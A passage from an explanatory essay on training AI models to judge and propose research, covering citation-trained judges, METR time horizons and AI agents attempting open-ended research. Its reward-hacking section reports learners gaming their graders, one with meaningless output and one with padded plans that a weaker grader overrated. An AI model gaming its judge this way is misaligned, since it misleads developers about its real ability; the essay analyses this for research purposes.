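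That knowledge came from other people's finished projects, so a machine can benefit from slow results without waiting for them. But nobody carried out the new plans, and all the machine-learning papers had been accepted at leading conferences. A rubric taken from an accepted paper can show what the researchers did, but not which of those things made the paper succeed, since researchers on failed projects may have done them too.

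### Learning taste from citations

In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) used citations, which accumulate after publication, to train a model called Scientific Judge. They collected 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and period in which one paper had far more citations than the other. The model read the title and abstract of each paper, reasoned about them and picked one paper. It got a reward of 1 if it picked the more cited paper and 0 otherwise.

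The researchers tested each pair twice with the papers in opposite orders, and counted an answer as correct only if the model chose the right paper both times. Random guessing would score about 25%. Training raised a 30-billion-parameter model's score from 69.7% to 82.7%, slightly above the 81.6% scored by GPT-5.4 Thinking, a much more general model. On papers from 2025, after the period covered by the training data, the trained model's score was 83.1%, up from 71.7% before training.

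The model still gained 8 to 12 percentage points when both papers in a pair were connected to the same professor or covered similar topics, so famous names don't explain the improvement. A version trained only on computer science also improved at physics, from 64% to 71%.

This value estimate was calibrated against hundreds of thousands of papers whose results were already known, far more than any scientist could follow. However, the model read abstracts, which usually report findings that a student choosing a problem wouldn't have yet. The training data also excluded pairs of papers with similar citation counts, and projects that never led to a paper, which have no citations to compare. The 2025 papers had had little time to collect citations, so the test on them favoured work that attracts attention quickly.

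Tong and colleagues then used a smaller version of the judge to train a second model, Scientific Thinker, to propose research ideas. The model produced several ideas for each starting paper. The judge compared them with one another, and the reward for each idea was the share of the others it beat. Three other language models rated the trained model's ideas above those of the untrained version 81.5% of the time.

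But most of that improvement didn't depend on citations. When a judge that had never trained on citations supplied the rewards, the resulting model still won 73.0% of its comparisons. So of the 31.5 points above 50%, the result expected from two equally good models, 23 came from training with an ordinary language model as the judge, and 8.5 came from what the judge had learned about citations.

No scientist tested the ideas. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, warns that the signals used for training and evaluation may share a bias. If language models all overrate ambitious-sounding abstracts, training with one of them as the judge will produce ideas that the others also overrate.

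### Reward hacking

Researchers call it reward hacking when a learner raises its score without doing the work the score is supposed to measure. The program that learned to get high scores from its judge with "dhdhdhdh" is an extreme case. Goel and colleagues saw a milder case, in which their learner's score from its own grader kept rising throughout training, but after about 120 steps the scores from a stronger grader, Claude 4 Sonnet, began to diverge from it. The later plans contained superfluous details, which may have led the weaker grader to score them too highly.

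The same thing happens when a student chooses easier pilots because she wants more of them to work. Training can make the problem much worse because a learner makes so many attempts. Suppose one plan in a thousand contains a kind of padding that wrongly earns full marks from the grader. A researcher who reads a hundred plans has a 90% chance of missing it. But Goel and colleagues' learner wrote eight plans for each goal, so one pass through 6,872 goals produces about 55,000 plans. About 55 of them would contain the padding. Each of these would probably score highest in its group of eight, so training would make the padding more common.

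A rough judge is still useful if its mistakes are random. But when a learner trains on the judge's feedback, the mistakes become systematic, because the learner produces more and more of whatever the judge overrates. More feedback from the same judge then makes the work worse.

Goel and colleagues limited the damage by using the model from step 100, before the graders disagreed. Even that model had learned to write less feasible plans, because its grader was bad at judging cost and effort. They point out that a company training the most capable model would have no stronger model to check it with and would need human experts instead. A developer can also correct a judge with new final results. A judge of papers could learn from new citations every year, but a judge of five-year projects would have to wait until some finished.

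### What METR's time horizons can show

These experiments used fairly small models. The largest models are better evidence of how far skills learned from short lessons might transfer, but developers publish little about how they trained them.

METR's 50% time horizon rose from a few minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, to at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview by May 2026. This rise doesn't show whether developers trained on many long tasks or mostly on shorter ones. Tasks that take a skilled person 16 hours are expensive to write and check, so it is reasonable to suspect that developers used mostly shorter ones and that the skill carried over, as it did in the Sudoku experiment.

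Even a full list of the training tasks wouldn't be enough to work out the effective horizon. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a small change has raised a model's success rate on 16-hour tasks from 50% to 51%. Using only final results, the developer would need about 39,000 attempts with each version, or about 142 years of experience in total if the model experiences each task as 16 hours long. If a program checks each few minutes of work, the same change might show up after a tiny fraction of that experience. A model with a time horizon of 16 hours could therefore have an effective horizon far shorter or far longer than that.

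The choice of tasks also affects METR's figures. When METR (2026) introduced a new set of tasks in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, while those for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for the systems. A system therefore has to learn much less to go from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on METR's chart.

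In November 2026, METR published a newer assessment, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities kept growing exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that required judgement than at programming. Models designed new tests of AI systems, but METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

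Programs can check code, so developers can give a model plenty of early feedback on its coding. Models are better at coding than at judgement, as one would expect if they learn best where such feedback is good. This gap isn't proof, because judgement may be harder for other reasons or rarer in the training tasks.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally show much shorter horizons on real work than METR's chart implies. He also says that OpenAI's horizon for 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than people had projected from the chart. These data count against assuming that skill on checkable tasks carries over fully to messier ones, but they don't identify what the models lack, because real work differs from METR's tasks in many ways.

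### Agents with an open research question

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, looked more closely at how an agent performs when it has to use judgement. They gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central question from each of two unpublished machine learning papers. The agent had six days, $3,000 of computing credit for the model and more for experiments. It could search the web, but the answers weren't online. The original researchers then reviewed the agent's papers as they would conference submissions.

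The agents did all the engineering without human help. Both papers still got clear rejections, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The reviewers objected to poorly chosen data and experiments, and to conclusions that didn't follow from the evidence. The agents had begun with ideas much like those of the original researchers, but dismissed them after tests on small or artificial data sets.

The researchers had told the agents to get reviews from other AI systems, and those reviews identified many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, so a lack of criticism wasn't the main problem. Over dozens of rounds, these reviews never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and continuing in the same direction. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, never fundamentally changed course after that, and finished with more than half of their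 credit for the model unspent.

Intermediate feedback helps only a learner who can work out what to change, and the agents in these runs could not. A student told every week that her paper would be rejected would probably reconsider the project. The agents' failure fits Cotra's worry about skills such as knowing when to abandon a project, for which nobody has a short test.

The evidence is limited to two papers. The reviewers knew an AI had written what they were reading, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. On one of the papers, a run with a different model (GPT-5.6 Sol) and different software had nearly all the same problems, so the choice of agent probably doesn't explain the result.

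The experiment also didn't train the agents. They received the criticism while they worked, and it didn't change their parameters. The result therefore shows what they hadn't learned from earlier training, but leaves open whether a model could learn to respond to criticism if developers rewarded it for doing so.

Using expert verdicts like these as the reward would be slow. To show that a change had doubled an agent's acceptance rate from 30% to 60%, a developer would need about 40 papers from each version, by the formula for comparing success rates. At six days each, the 80 papers would take the agents 480 days of work in total. The developer could run the agents in parallel, but would still need 80 unpublished papers and experts willing to spend days on each review.
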